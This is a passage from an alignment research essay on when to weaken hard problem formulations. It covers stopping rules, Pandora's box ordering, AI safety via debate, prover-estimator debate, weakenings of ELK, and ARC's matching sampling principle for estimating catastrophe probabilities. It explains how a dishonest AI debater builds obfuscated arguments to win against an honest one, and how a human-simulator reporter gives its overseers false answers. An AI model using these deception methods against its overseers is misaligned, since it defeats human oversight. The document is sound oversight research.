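Practice is one such reason. Suppose a new team's first five attempts each have a 1% chance of success if the formulation is solvable, and later attempts have a 10% chance. The first attempt has an expected gain of only 0.4, so under the rule the team would not start, but the whole plan has an expected net gain of about 15. The chapter describes a similar difficulty with fishing, where the payoff is the number of fish caught minus a penalty for the time spent. The one-step rule works if the remaining fish get harder to catch over time or stay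 equally hard, but not if they get easier.

A team can also divide its work into attempts too small to succeed. Cotton-Barratt, in an essay on problems of unknown difficulty, observes that an extra $100 has almost no chance of solving nuclear fusion today, but this is little evidence about the value of a larger investment. Similarly, a proof that needs two months of preparation will look worthless if the team only considers the next month. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* suggests comparing stopping now with continuing for any fixed number of further steps. A team about to stop could therefore estimate the value of the next six months as a whole, as well as the next month.

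### When the chance of success is uncertain

The value of h is unknown for an unsolved problem. Suppose the team thinks h is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.09. The average is still 0.05, but the team stops after 11 failures instead of 20. Each failure makes the lower value more plausible, and after 11 of them the expected value of h, if the formulation is solvable, has fallen to 0.033. So the team stops even though it still thinks there is a 29% chance that the formulation is solvable.

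The formula with a fixed h gives the wrong answer here, but looking one step ahead is still optimal. *ILA Stopping Rules for a Search with Uncertain Sensor Capability* (Tatsuno and Kisi, 1982) proves the corresponding result for a searcher who knows neither whether an object is in the area nor how good the sensor is. The expected return from the search keeps falling as long as the searcher learns only that it has not yet succeeded.

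Other information about the sensor can make the one-step rule fail. Tatsuno and Kisi propose scattering "dummies", false objects that give the same signal as the real one, and counting how often the sensor finds them. Finding a dummy suggests that the sensor is good. That raises the chance of finding the real object if it is there, but it also makes the failure to find it so far stronger evidence that it isn't. The expected return from another search can therefore rise or fall, and a searcher who was about to stop might have reason to continue. Tatsuno and Kisi give a condition under which the one-step rule still works.

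Dummies can save a lot of time when the searcher insists on being thorough. In one numerical example, the object has a 50% chance of being in the area. The searcher needs an average of 13.3 units of time without dummies, and 4.3 with them, to find it with an overall probability of 0.4993. For a target of 0.4357, the average times are 1.22 and 1.16.

A theory team could try something similar with problems that others have solved but whose solutions the team has not seen. If it solves them quickly, its failures on the real problem become better evidence that the formulation is unsolvable. Suitable test problems would be hard to find, though, because they need to resemble a problem that nobody fully understands.

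Cotton-Barratt treats a deeper kind of ignorance, in which people don't know the difficulty of a problem even to within a factor of ten. He suggests spreading the probability evenly over the logarithm of the total effort required. If a solution takes somewhere between 1 and 1,000 units of work, each doubling of the total effort within that range has the same prior chance of producing it, about 10%. After z units without success, the chance that one more unit succeeds is

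1 / (z × ln(1,000/z)).

This is about 2.2% after 10 units and 1.3% after 20. The formula assumes the problem is solvable, but Cotton-Barratt warns that some problems will turn out to be impossible. A team working on a worst-case formulation would also have to allow for that.

### Attempts that depend on each other

The stopping calculation also assumes that attempts fail independently. With a starting p of 0.4 and h = 0.05, treating the 197 proposals in the ELK contest as independent attempts gives a chance of about 1 in 37,000 that the problem is solvable. Grouping the proposals into two dozen families and counting each family as one attempt gives 16%. Neither number is a real estimate for ELK, but nearly all the apparent certainty in the first comes from counting similar failures separately.

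Failures can also make the remaining options look better. In an example from Ross, an object is in one of two boxes. Each search costs 50, and finding the object pays 100. The first box contains it with probability 0.4, and a search there always finds it. The second contains it with probability 0.6, but a search there finds it only 65% of the time. One search of either box loses money on average, and so does the best plan with two searches. With three searches allowed, the searcher should start with the first box. If it is empty, the object must be in the second, where each search returns 65 on average for a cost of 50, and the searcher can try again after a miss. A searcher who plans only two searches ahead would stop too early.

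If a team is confident that one of two approaches must work, ruling out one makes the other more likely to work. This effect is weaker for a worst-case formulation that may have no solution, because each failure also raises the probability that nothing works.

A new technique changes the calculation more abruptly. After 20 failures, a technique that raised h from 0.05 to 0.2 would make the next attempt worth 3.9 instead of 0.96. If the technique might come from elsewhere, the team can stop now and return if it appears. If the team would discover it only by continuing to work, the value of an attempt should include the chance of discovering it. With the numbers above, having the technique would be worth about 8 at that stage, so even a 1% chance of discovering it per attempt would justify a twenty-first attempt.

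### Which formulation to try first

A team could start with the weaker version of a problem and return to the stronger one later, rather than exhausting the stronger one first. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) solves a general version of this choice. A searcher called Pandora faces a set of closed boxes, each with a known opening cost and a known probability distribution for the prize inside. She may open them in any order and stop whenever she likes, but she keeps only the best prize she finds.

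Weitzman gives each box a reservation price, the size of a certain prize that would leave Pandora indifferent between taking it and opening the box. Without discounting for time, the reservation price z of a box with cost c and prize x satisfies

c = the expected value of max(x − z, 0).

Pandora should open the box with the highest reservation price first, and stop when the best prize she has is larger than the reservation price of every closed box. If a box contains a prize R with probability q and nothing otherwise, the equation gives

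z = R − c/q.

Here is an illustrative choice between two formulations, treating a whole research project on each as one box.

| | Strong formulation | Weak formulation |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a solution | 100 | 40 |
| Probability of success | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Cost | 4 | 3 |
| Expected net value on its own | 6 | 21 |
| Reservation price | 60 | 35 |

The weak formulation looks much better on its own, but the strong one should go first. If the team starts with the strong formulation and turns to the weak one only after failing, the expected total is

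−4 + 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 21 = 24.9.

If it starts with the weak formulation, it should try the strong one afterwards whatever happens. After a success on the weak one, it already has 40, but the strong formulation's reservation price is 60. Continuing gives −4 + 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 40 = 42 on average. The expected total is

−3 + 0.6 × 42 + 0.4 × 6 = 24.6.

The difference is small. It arises because starting with the strong formulation saves the cost of the weak one, 3, in the one case in ten where the strong one succeeds, while starting with the weak one saves nothing. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) gives the same explanation for a similar example, in which Pandora would open the riskier box after the safer one whatever the safer one contained.

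In Weitzman's own example, from industrial research, a company chooses which of two technologies to develop first. One is cheaper and quicker to develop, less risky, and has a higher expected value. On its own it is worth 55.5, compared with 19.7 for its rival. The company should still develop the rival first, because it has a 20% chance of a saving so large that the company wouldn't need the safer technology. The best plan that starts with the rival is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for the best plan that starts with the safer technology.

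The rule favours ambition only when the prizes differ. If every box might contain the same prize, Pandora should first open the one with the highest probability of success per unit of effort. Similarly, researchers with several methods for the same formulation should start with the one that has the best chance of success for the effort it takes.

The stopping calculation fits the same framework. After n failures, another attempt has a prize of V and a success probability of p_n × h, so its reservation price is V − c/(p_n × h). The team should continue while that price is at least W, which is the earlier rule rearranged.

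### Deadlines

Weitzman's rule assumes that Pandora can open as many boxes as she wants. Weitzman warns that when she can open only some of them, his rule does not determine which ones to open. Once she has chosen them, the rule gives the right order. If the team has time for only one of the two projects, it should choose the weak formulation, which is worth 21 compared with 6.

Even a small risk of running out of time can reverse the order. In this example, starting with the strong formulation gains 0.3 if the team gets to do both projects and loses 15 if it has to stop after the first. A 2% chance of having to stop is enough to make the weak formulation the better place to start. A team that expects powerful AI systems soon, or whose funding is uncertain, would need unusual confidence in its schedule to start with the strong formulation.

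Weitzman suggests that a high discount rate can partly represent a deadline. If results lose a tenth of their value during each project, the reservation prices become about 26 for the strong formulation and 29 for the weak one. The team would now start with the weak one, even though it can still attempt both.

A deadline also limits the time available for more attempts. If the fallback needs ten months of work and the team has fifteen, the team can spend at most five on the strong formulation without putting the fallback at risk, regardless of whether the stopping rule would allow a twentieth attempt.

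### What the ordering takes for granted

The order also depends on the weak solution keeping its value while the team works on something else. If AI developers would adopt it now but not in two years, the example leaves out the value lost by delaying it. A weak solution might also be useful while work on the strong one continues. Weitzman notes that when a project provides benefits before the search ends, it may be best to start with an inexpensive, low-risk one. In this example, the order would reverse if a successful weak solution provided just over 0.5 of extra benefit in the meantime.

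Pandora must also open a box before taking what is inside. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, drops this requirement and finds that the order and the stopping rule may change. For an alignment team, taking an unopened box would mean adopting a method for the weak formulation without checking that it works. This would save the cost of 3 in the example, but the example assumes that a method that fails is worth nothing. If people relied on a faulty method to control a powerful AI system, the result could be much worse than nothing.

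Weitzman's least suitable assumption for this use is independence, which means that opening one box reveals nothing about the others. *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam 1999) shows that reservation prices remain optimal for many kinds of learning during the search, but Weitzman thought that the best strategy could become very complicated once the prizes themselves were related. A strong formulation and its weakening are related because any solution to the strong one also solves the weak one, so if the weak one has no solution, neither does the strong one.

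In the extreme case, the team can succeed on the strong formulation only if it would also succeed on the weak one. Starting with the strong formulation is then worth 23.3, and starting with the weak one is worth 24.6. If the team fails on the weak formulation, it can skip the strong one, which saves 4 in four cases out of ten. Even if the two are less tightly related, the weak formulation should go first whenever failing on it would cut the strong formulation's chance of success from 10% to about 3% or less.

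## Adding an assumption or asking for less

A fallback's value depends on which weaker formulation the team picks. The team can weaken the problem by adding an assumption or by asking for less, either in what a method must achieve or in how efficiently it must do so. Both are easy to do badly, because almost any counterexample disappears once the formulation is weak enough.

Three tests help to tell a useful weakening from an empty one. They are a synthesis of the cases below, not a published standard.

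- The weakening removes the counterexample for a stated reason, so the team can point to the step in the failure story that can no longer happen.
- It does not admit a trivial solution, meaning a method that meets the letter of the new formulation but is no use to anyone. The first version of a later ARC conjecture had this defect.
- It still covers the danger that motivated the problem.

For the SmartVault, a team could assume that nobody tampers with the camera. This removes the counterexample for an obvious reason, but it fails the other two tests. A reporter that just describes the video would now count as a solution, and camera tampering was the original danger.

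### How debate ran into obfuscated arguments

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other. The systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. In an experiment with handwritten digits, the judge was a classifier that saw only a few pixels of each image. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

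The theoretical case for debate is an analogy with complexity theory. The judge in this analogy works in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can settle only questions in NP, roughly those whose answers have short proofs. With two debaters who play perfectly, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

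Perfect play may require an enormous amount of computation. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes what happened when people debated physics questions in front of human judges. Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules to stop most of them. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. Under the new rules, the opponent could question a saved copy of the debater that did not know how the debate had continued. These changes improved the method without changing the formulation.

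The researchers found no such fix for obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but neither knows which step contains the error. Suppose a number is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. The dishonest debater argues that it is prime by dividing the possible factors into ranges and claiming that each range contains no factor. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to find out which. A range picked at random will probably contain no factor.

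A judge might see through this argument, because testing whether a number is prime is plainly easier than factoring it. The judge had no such clue in the physics arguments. Barnes and Christiano describe how to construct such arguments. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim must also support the answer and sound like something an honest debater would argue. After doing this many times, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough false premises to defend almost anything.

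The judge cannot simply reject long arguments in which every step matters, because honest arguments can look the same. In two honest arguments from the physics debates, the debaters already had around 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side on a single step.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate could be used to verify only arguments that are small compared with the computation used in training, or so robust that they fail only if they contain many flaws. They believed that many important decisions cannot be supported by either kind of argument. Among other things, they suggested looking for a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find flaws. That would weaken the formulation, but they did not yet know what the restriction should be.

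*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) offered a different solution, a protocol in which the honest debater needs only limited computing time. But the debaters' work grows with the length of the full argument, whereas the original hope was that they could settle a huge argument by exploring a small part of it.

### The stability assumption

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) keeps that hope and adds an assumption. The two debaters have different jobs. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the true answer is yes. They then repeat the following steps:

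1. The prover breaks the current claim into q subclaims.
2. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim, which may depend on whether the earlier ones are true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and declares the estimator's probability for it too high, too low or about right. This subclaim becomes the current claim.

When the claims are simple enough, a person judges the current one directly.

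In each round, the scoring checks whether the estimator's probabilities fit together. Let p be the probability that the estimator gave for the current claim. A random draw decides which subclaims count as true, using the estimator's own probabilities, and M is 1 if the claim then follows and 0 if it doesn't. The prover receives

r^k × s × (M − p),

where s is 1 if the prover called p too low, −1 if the prover called it too high and 0 otherwise. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The round number k counts down to 0 and r is at most 1/4, so the stakes at least quadruple from each round to the next. In the last round, the person's verdict replaces M. The prover also gets a small payment at the start if the answer matches a random draw from the estimator's first probability.

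A dishonest prover now gains very little from an obfuscated argument, because the estimator does not have to find the flaw. Suppose one of nine subclaims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 1/9 chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true one, so the estimate is off by only 1/9, and after another round of obfuscation it is off by at most 1/81. More generally, the paper proves that some estimator strategy always produces probabilities that the prover cannot tell from the truth. The computation this strategy needs grows exponentially with q, but when q is small, it needs only moderately more than the prover's strategy.

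This proof shows that a good estimator exists, but not how to find one. It builds the strategy step by step using the true answers, which would take an exponential amount of computation to obtain. Developers would have to rely on training to find something as good.

The assumption is needed for the opposite case, in which the prover is honest and the estimator is dishonest. If the main claim is true and depends on nine subclaims, all true and all necessary, the estimator can give each subclaim 90% and the main claim 39%, which is 0.9 to the ninth power. These estimates are consistent, so the prover can't point out a contradiction. In the next round, the estimator can support each 90% estimate with nine estimates of about 98.8%. The large error in the main estimate is gradually divided into many errors so small that a human judge has almost nothing to catch.

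Stability rules this out. In the main theorem, an argument is stable if changing the probability of every subclaim by less than ε changes the probability of the main claim by less than ε/2. So if the estimator is wrong about the main claim by ε/2 or more, it must be wrong about some subclaim by at least ε. The honest prover keeps choosing the subclaim with the largest error. Eventually the estimator's probabilities become accurate again or a person decides, and the prover then wins back more than all its earlier losses because the stakes have grown.

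The appendix proves a graded version, in which an error in the subclaims may grow by up to a factor of ρ on its way up to the claim. The honest prover is then guaranteed a reward of 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels at which the prover splits claims. The table applies both versions to claims with nine subclaims, using ε = 0.1 and d = 4.

| What the main claim needs | Largest change in its probability (main theorem allows less than 0.05) | ρ in the graded version | Honest prover's guaranteed reward |
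|---|---|---|---|
| All nine subclaims | 0.61 | 9 | 1/59,049 |
| A majority of the nine | 0.001 | 1.8 | About 1/19 |

The majority argument needs a ρ of 1.8 because the graded version lets the estimator treat several subclaims as failing together. An argument in which every step is necessary does not meet the main theorem's condition. The graded version allows such an argument, but the reward for honesty is so small that training would hardly ever detect it.

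*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a shorter account of the same work, stresses that the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. If the honest side has no stable argument, the prover may get little reward for telling the truth, but it still gains nothing by lying.

Developers could also notice the failure from the prover's payoff. For questions of length *n* that meet the assumptions, the main theorem guarantees an honest prover an average payoff of almost 1/*n*. Against a good enough estimator, a prover that answers a fraction *a* of questions correctly gets at most *a*/*n* plus a small error term. If the payoff is well below 1/*n*, developers therefore have reason not to trust the answers. This is a good property for an added assumption, since nobody needs to know beforehand whether it holds. The theorem's guarantees are averages over many questions,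 so the paper weakens the worst-case goal in this respect too.

The formulation needed another condition to rule out a trivial solution. In a comment on the post, Irving explained that one can re-encode any problem algebraically so that every claim has plenty of independent evidence, which would make every argument stable. But the debaters would have no idea how to evaluate the new claims. The theorem therefore also requires that the honest prover can correctly answer every subclaim in its own argument.

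### Whether important questions have stable arguments

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives one condition under which stable arguments exist. If every judgment a person has to make is supported by enough independent pieces of evidence, the prover can replace each judgment with a majority vote over its evidence, and a few errors no longer change the result. The paper proves this for the stability condition in its main theorem. It compares the requirement to sensitivity checks in a scientific meta-analysis, where researchers leave out one study at a time to see whether the conclusion holds.

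But a person cannot tell whether evidence is independent by judging each piece separately. Three studies may agree because they all used the same faulty instrument. The paper acknowledges this limitation and leaves open how a judge should decide whether evidence is independent.

Brown-Cohen and Irving acknowledge that it is also an open question whether most questions that matter have stable arguments in practice. In her reply to their post, Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She pointed out that the protocol does not solve the examples she and Christiano had started from. They already knew that a judge could stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but they had wanted a way to tell long honest arguments from obfuscated ones.

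Jacob Pfau, another researcher in the discussion, thought the result would be a bigger update for most people who knew about the problem, and asked why she did not see it that way. They disagree partly about what the problem was. The protocol removes a serious counterexample for someone who feared that a dishonest debater would win. But if the goal was for debate to reveal everything a model knows, the counterexample still stands, and the protocol leaves the question unanswered.

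The physics debates are some evidence against the assumption, since the honest arguments in them often depended on a difference of a few percentage points. Barnes acknowledged that the honest debaters may have used poor tactics and could have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence. She also thought it was easy to find things that debaters know but cannot defend with a compact and stable argument. Her example was translating a language without parallel texts, where a model's knowledge comes from a great many small regularities. She was unsure how common such cases are.

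Irving thought the later experiments on scalable oversight (supervising AI systems on tasks too hard for people to check directly) were too underpowered to detect the problem. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports experiments on code and logic in which most of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and removing the rebuttal rounds made almost no difference. Experiments like these are a weak test of stability, which matters only when errors can build up over several rounds. Pfau proposed a more direct test, in which debaters argue about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, and only the debaters can see the proof. Their arguments would have to draw on mathematical taste, and he was unsure what would count as independent evidence in such a debate.

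Other assumptions came up in the same discussion. One commenter asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is but the estimator doesn't. Irving answered that the theory assumes the two have similar knowledge and ability, and that a much stronger prover could win dishonestly. Another commenter asked about judges with a systematic bias, such as a tendency to believe good news, and Irving agreed that this could break the method.

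*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines an argument developers could use to show that an AI system is safe. It lists stability and good human input among the argument's requirements, so anyone who relies on the argument can see which claims to investigate.

On present evidence, assuming stability removes the counterexample for a clear reason without making the problem trivial, but nobody yet knows how much of the original danger it covers. If the decisions that most need oversight rarely have stable arguments, debate will be safe but unhelpful for them, and developers will be tempted to make them without its protection.

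### Asking ELK for less

ELK already requires little, because narrow elicitation covers only plain matters of fact. Christiano and colleagues argue that honest answers about these may be enough even to define an acceptable goal for a very general and powerful AI system. In the SmartVault example, people can refuse a plan once the reporter answers that the video does not show what is really happening, without having to understand how the tampering would work.

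This smaller requirement removes counterexamples that depend on vague or disputed questions, but not the main counterexample to ELK, the human simulator, which gives a false answer even to the plain question of whether the diamond is still there.

A team could go further and ask only for a warning whenever the sensors are unreliable. An alarm that always rings would satisfy this, so the formulation also has to limit false alarms. *Implications of automated ontology identification* rules out a similar trivial solution, a reporter that always answers no, by requiring the reporter to answer yes in at least one new case.

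Christiano and colleagues also considered the more ordinary fallback of installing many cameras that watch one another. They thought independent sensors were sensible but did not want to rely on them, because a number of sensors that works against one AI system might fail against a more capable one. They also thought it dangerous to let an AI system search for plans that fool its owners when only the number of cameras keeps it from succeeding.

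### Giving up competitiveness

Dropping the competitiveness requirement is another way to ask for less. An early reader of the ELK report suggested rewarding the predictor for using concepts that people can study and understand. If the predictor had recognizable parts for diamonds, robbers and cameras, the reporter would have little to translate.

ARC rejected the approach of requiring a predictor to use human concepts because the best predictor might use concepts that no person can follow. A developer who imposed the requirement would then get worse predictions, and competitors who did not impose it would pull ahead. ARC acknowledged that the approach might work in practice if the predictions were only slightly worse and developers agreed to accept that, but it was not looking for a solution that depended on those conditions.

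ARC is much less strict about the cost of the reporter. If training the reporter costs about 10% as much as training the predictor, doubling that cost adds only another 10%. Changing how the predictor learns could do far more harm, because it could rule out the ways of thinking that make the predictor good. A team that relaxes the cost requirement should therefore specify whether it is relaxing it for the reporter or the predictor.

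If any loss of performance is acceptable, the problem has a nearly trivial solution. Developers could train the AI system to predict what people would predict, and improve those predictions with science and debate. This avoids the gap between what the system knows and what people know, but gives up most of the benefit of a superhuman predictor.

A more interesting version still requires superhuman performance but allows any amount of computation. When a reader asked for such a solution, Christiano replied that he did not know one and would count it as major progress. More computation would not remove the main obstacle from the ELK contest, which is that simulating a person takes less computation than honest translation. Some counterexamples do depend on how much computation a strategy needs, such as the one against using AI assistants to improve people's understanding of the world. Christiano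 guessed that this strategy would probably fail even with unlimited resources, though he found it less obvious why.

More money would remove only some of the counterexamples, and it would not stop someone from building the efficient but dishonest system anyway. A team that drops the competitiveness requirement therefore has to replace it with an assumption about coordination, for example that every developer able to build such a system will accept a tenfold increase in cost.

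### A precedent from cryptography

Cryptographers succeeded with a weaker requirement for program obfuscation. An obfuscator rewrites a program to make its code hard to understand without changing its behavior. The most natural goal is virtual black-box obfuscation, under which the rewritten code reveals only what people could efficiently learn by running the program. In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001), Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program.

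The core of the proof uses two programs that share two long random secrets, a and b. The first outputs b if its input is a, and outputs 0 otherwise. The second takes another program as its input and checks whether it outputs b when given a. Someone who can only run the two programs will almost certainly never guess a, so they can't tell the first from a program that always outputs 0. But anyone who has the first program's code, however scrambled, can tell immediately by giving that code to the second program.

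The same paper proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, nobody should be able to efficiently tell their obfuscated versions apart. This removes the counterexample because the first program and the program that always outputs 0 behave differently on input a, so the requirement does not cover them. An obfuscator cannot meet the requirement by leaving programs unchanged, since two programs can do the same thing with visibly different code.

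For years it was unclear whether anyone could build such an obfuscator or do much with it. Garg and colleagues published the first candidate in 2013. Around the same time, Sahai and Waters showed how to use indistinguishability obfuscation to build many kinds of cryptographic tools, including public-key encryption. In 2020, Jain, Lin and Sahai gave a construction whose security depends on well-studied assumptions, though such constructions are still far too slow for everyday use.

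This history shows that an impossibility proof for a strong requirement may not rule out a useful weaker one, and that the details of the proof can help people find the weaker one. It also shows that a weaker requirement may look almost worthless for a decade before anyone finds a use for it, so a team should be cautious about assigning its fallback a low value just because it cannot yet name an application.

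But this example doesn't show how often weakening a definition works, because weaker definitions that turn out to be useless, or as impossible as the originals, rarely become famous. In the same paper, Barak and colleagues proposed another weakening, differing-inputs obfuscation, which also covers programs that give different outputs on some inputs, provided those inputs are hard to find. In 2014, Garg, Gentry, Halevi and Wichs gave evidence that it cannot exist in its general form. Cryptographers could also wait twelve years for a candidate and use other tools in the meantime. An alignment team that expects powerful AI systems soon may be unable to do either.

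### Which counterexamples call for these weakenings

Adding an assumption is most promising when all the counterexamples depend on one premise about the problem that might be false in the cases that matter. The obfuscated arguments that defeated debate ranged in subject from prime numbers to icebergs, but each worked only because a few hidden errors could overturn the argument. Brown-Cohen and Irving could therefore exclude them all with one condition on arguments.

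Asking for less is the better choice when the counterexamples break a guarantee that the application doesn't need. Barak and colleagues' counterexample to virtual black-box obfuscation was a pair of programs that behave differently on one secret input. Many applications don't need a guarantee about such pairs, so cryptographers could drop it and keep the rest.

For ELK, a team could assume that simulating a person is no simpler or faster than translating honestly, and most of the failures in the contest would go away. But a simple penalty on the reporter's complexity or computing time might then be enough, so the assumption would remove nearly all of the difficulty that the method was meant to overcome. The assumption is also least plausible for very capable predictors with alien concepts, which are the ones that made ELK worth solving. Asking for less does not help, because the simulator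 gives false answers about even the simplest facts. The contest strategies had to work without knowing how the particular predictor represents the world, and neither weakening would supply that information.

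## Granting the solver more access

The weakenings in the previous section leave the solver with the same information as before. A team can also hand over some of the information that the solver previously had to find. The original problem was to find one method M that succeeds in every plausible situation s. If the solver also receives advice π about the situation, researchers only need to establish that

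∃ method M, ∀ plausible situations s, ∃ advice π: M succeeds in s with the help of π.

One method must still handle every situation, but the advice can differ for each. In the debate about the product of two large primes, the honest debater could not expose the lie because nobody could find the factors. Given one factor as advice, the debater could expose it with a single division.

Somebody still has to supply that factor, which is easy for whoever made the number by multiplying two primes but may be infeasible for anyone who sees only the product. A formulation with advice is therefore useful only if someone can get the advice in practice. ARC hopes that AI developers are like the person who made the number, because they can watch a network while it trains.

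### Estimating the chance of a catastrophe

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) starts from a simple training scheme. Developers build a detector C that outputs 1 if an output of the model M is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. They search for a distribution D of inputs on which catastrophes are as likely as possible, and meanwhile adjust the model to make catastrophes on D as unlikely as possible. Both steps need an estimate of

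E_{x∼D}[C(M(x))],

which is the probability of a catastrophe when the input x comes from D.

A capable model might fool the detector, but ARC treats that as a separate problem. Even with a perfect detector, random sampling reveals very little about rare events. Developers may also be unable to run the detector on everything the model does after release, because a careful detector could take much longer to run than the model.

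Knowledge of the model's structure could help a great deal. Suppose that C outputs 1 only if three conditions all hold, that each holds with probability one in a million, and that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Finding one catastrophe by sampling outputs takes about 10¹⁸ samples, or 32 years at a billion samples per second. A solver who knows the structure can instead estimate the probability of each condition separately with about a million samples and multiply the results. That takes about 3 million samples, or 0.003 seconds at the same speed.

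A million samples per condition gives only a rough estimate, since each condition will occur about once. Estimating each probability to within about 10% would take about 300 million samples in total, still a tiny fraction of 10¹⁸. A mistake about the structure would cause a far larger error. If the three conditions always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

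ARC doesn't expect real networks to have structure this simple, or structure that people can follow. The advice might be as large as the network and just as hard to read, because an algorithm would use it rather than a person.

### The first statement, and why it fails

ARC calls its general claim the matching sampling principle. Let M_θ be a network with architecture M and parameters θ, which takes a string x of random bits and outputs a number. In the scheme above, M_θ would be the model and the detector combined. According to the first version of the principle, every architecture M has an estimator G such that, for every θ, there is advice π of length at most O(|θ|) with which, for every tolerance ε > 0:

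1. G runs in time O(Time(M_θ) / ε²).
2. (G(θ, π, ε) − E_x[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² × Var_x[M_θ(x)].
3. G is mechanistic.

The first two conditions describe the performance of ordinary sampling. Running the network on 1/ε² random inputs takes Time(M_θ)/ε², and averaging the outputs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance. Suppose the network outputs 1 on 49% of inputs and 0 on the rest, and ε is 0.01. The estimator has time for about 10,000 runs, and its error must be at most about half a percentage point.

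The third condition excludes sampling itself. A mechanistic estimator deduces its answer from the network's structure and never assumes that untried inputs behave like those it has tried. Suppose a rough argument suggests an average output of 0, but the estimator tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampler would estimate 1. A mechanistic estimator with no further advice should answer 100/2ⁿ, where n is the number of input bits, because it has checked only 100 of the 2ⁿ inputs. If the network always outputs 1, ARC expects a short explanation to exist, and the estimator may answer 1 once it has that explanation.

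ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so the principle is not yet a precise mathematical claim. Researchers could disagree about whether a particular estimator satisfies it.

A small example shows how advice could help. Suppose the circuit is (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃), and each input is independently 1 half the time. The circuit outputs 1 only when all three inputs are 1, so the correct probability is 1/8. A crude estimator that treats the two brackets as independent gives each a probability of 1/4, and so gives the whole circuit 1/16. The estimate is wrong because both brackets contain x₂, which good advice would point out.

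Some facts have no such explanation. In another of ARC's examples, a circuit has 100 input bits but only the first 10 matter, and it outputs 1 on 49% of the 1,024 combinations of those ten. The advice should identify the ten bits, but the 49% is an accident, so the estimator then has to run the circuit on all 1,024 combinations.

This example also explains why ARC aims only to match sampling. If the estimator has time to check only 512 combinations, it can count the rest as half ones and half zeros. If the outputs are as patternless as coin flips, its typical error will be about 1.1 percentage points, a small improvement on the 2.2 for 512 random samples. ARC hopes that an estimator that can match sampling on every network would do much better on trained networks, which have much more structure.

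The statement fails because the advice π can contain the answer. If π includes E_x[M_θ(x)], the estimator can copy it and meet the requirements on length, time and accuracy without any understanding of the network. A good weakening has to exclude trivial solutions like this.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) closes a similar loophole differently. It uses explanations of small networks to compute guaranteed lower bounds on their accuracy. A good explanation gives a better bound with less computation, but the bound has to be valid whatever the explanation contains. This rules out a program that copies a number from the explanation, because the number might be false. A program that always returns 0 is allowed but useless, and one that runs the network on every input is exact but slow.

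### Asking many questions with one piece of advice

ARC instead changed the question. In its main statement, the network takes two inputs, a context c and the random bits x, and the estimator has to find the average output for a context drawn at random. In the training scheme, for example, c might specify the task and x the remaining details. The accuracy condition becomes

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].

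The advice may depend on θ but not on c, so it would have to contain the answer for every context. With a 50-bit context there are about 10¹⁵ answers, far too many to fit in advice roughly as large as a trillion-parameter network. If there were only a thousand contexts, the advice could still list every answer, so the repair works only when there are far more contexts than answers the advice can hold.

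This change makes the principle harder to satisfy because the same advice must now serve a huge number of questions. It also makes the principle easier to satisfy because the estimator only has to be accurate on average over contexts. If all the permitted error fell in one context in a million, the error there could be 1,000 times the usual limit.

The Alignment Research Center could not require the estimator to be accurate in every context, because a context might itself be a program that the network runs. The advice cannot depend on the context, so the estimator would have to predict the average output of the worst possible program with no advice about it.

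### Train and explain

The main statement says only that good advice exists, which is no help to a developer who can't find it. ARC therefore has another version, called "train and explain". A training algorithm T turns a random seed s into parameters θ = T(s). The seed stands for all the random choices in training, such as the initial parameters and the order of the data. A second algorithm E, which can depend on T, turns the same seed into advice π = E(s), and must satisfy

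Time(E) ≤ O(Time(T)).

The accuracy condition is now an average over seeds as well as contexts:

E_{c,s}[(G(T(s), E(s), c, ε) − E_x[M_{T(s)}(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_{c,s}[Var_x[M_{T(s)}(c, x)]].

ARC pictures E running alongside training and adding to the explanation whenever training adds structure to the network. In the earlier analogy, E would be given the primes as they are multiplied, so it would not have to factor the product.

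| Version | Advice | Accuracy | What became harder | What became easier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | Exists for every θ | For one average output | | |
| Main statement | Exists for every θ and does not depend on c | On average over contexts | One piece of advice must serve many questions | Large errors are allowed in rare contexts |
| Train and explain | E finds it within a constant multiple of the training time | On average over contexts and seeds | Advice must be findable as well as exist | Failures are allowed on rare training runs |

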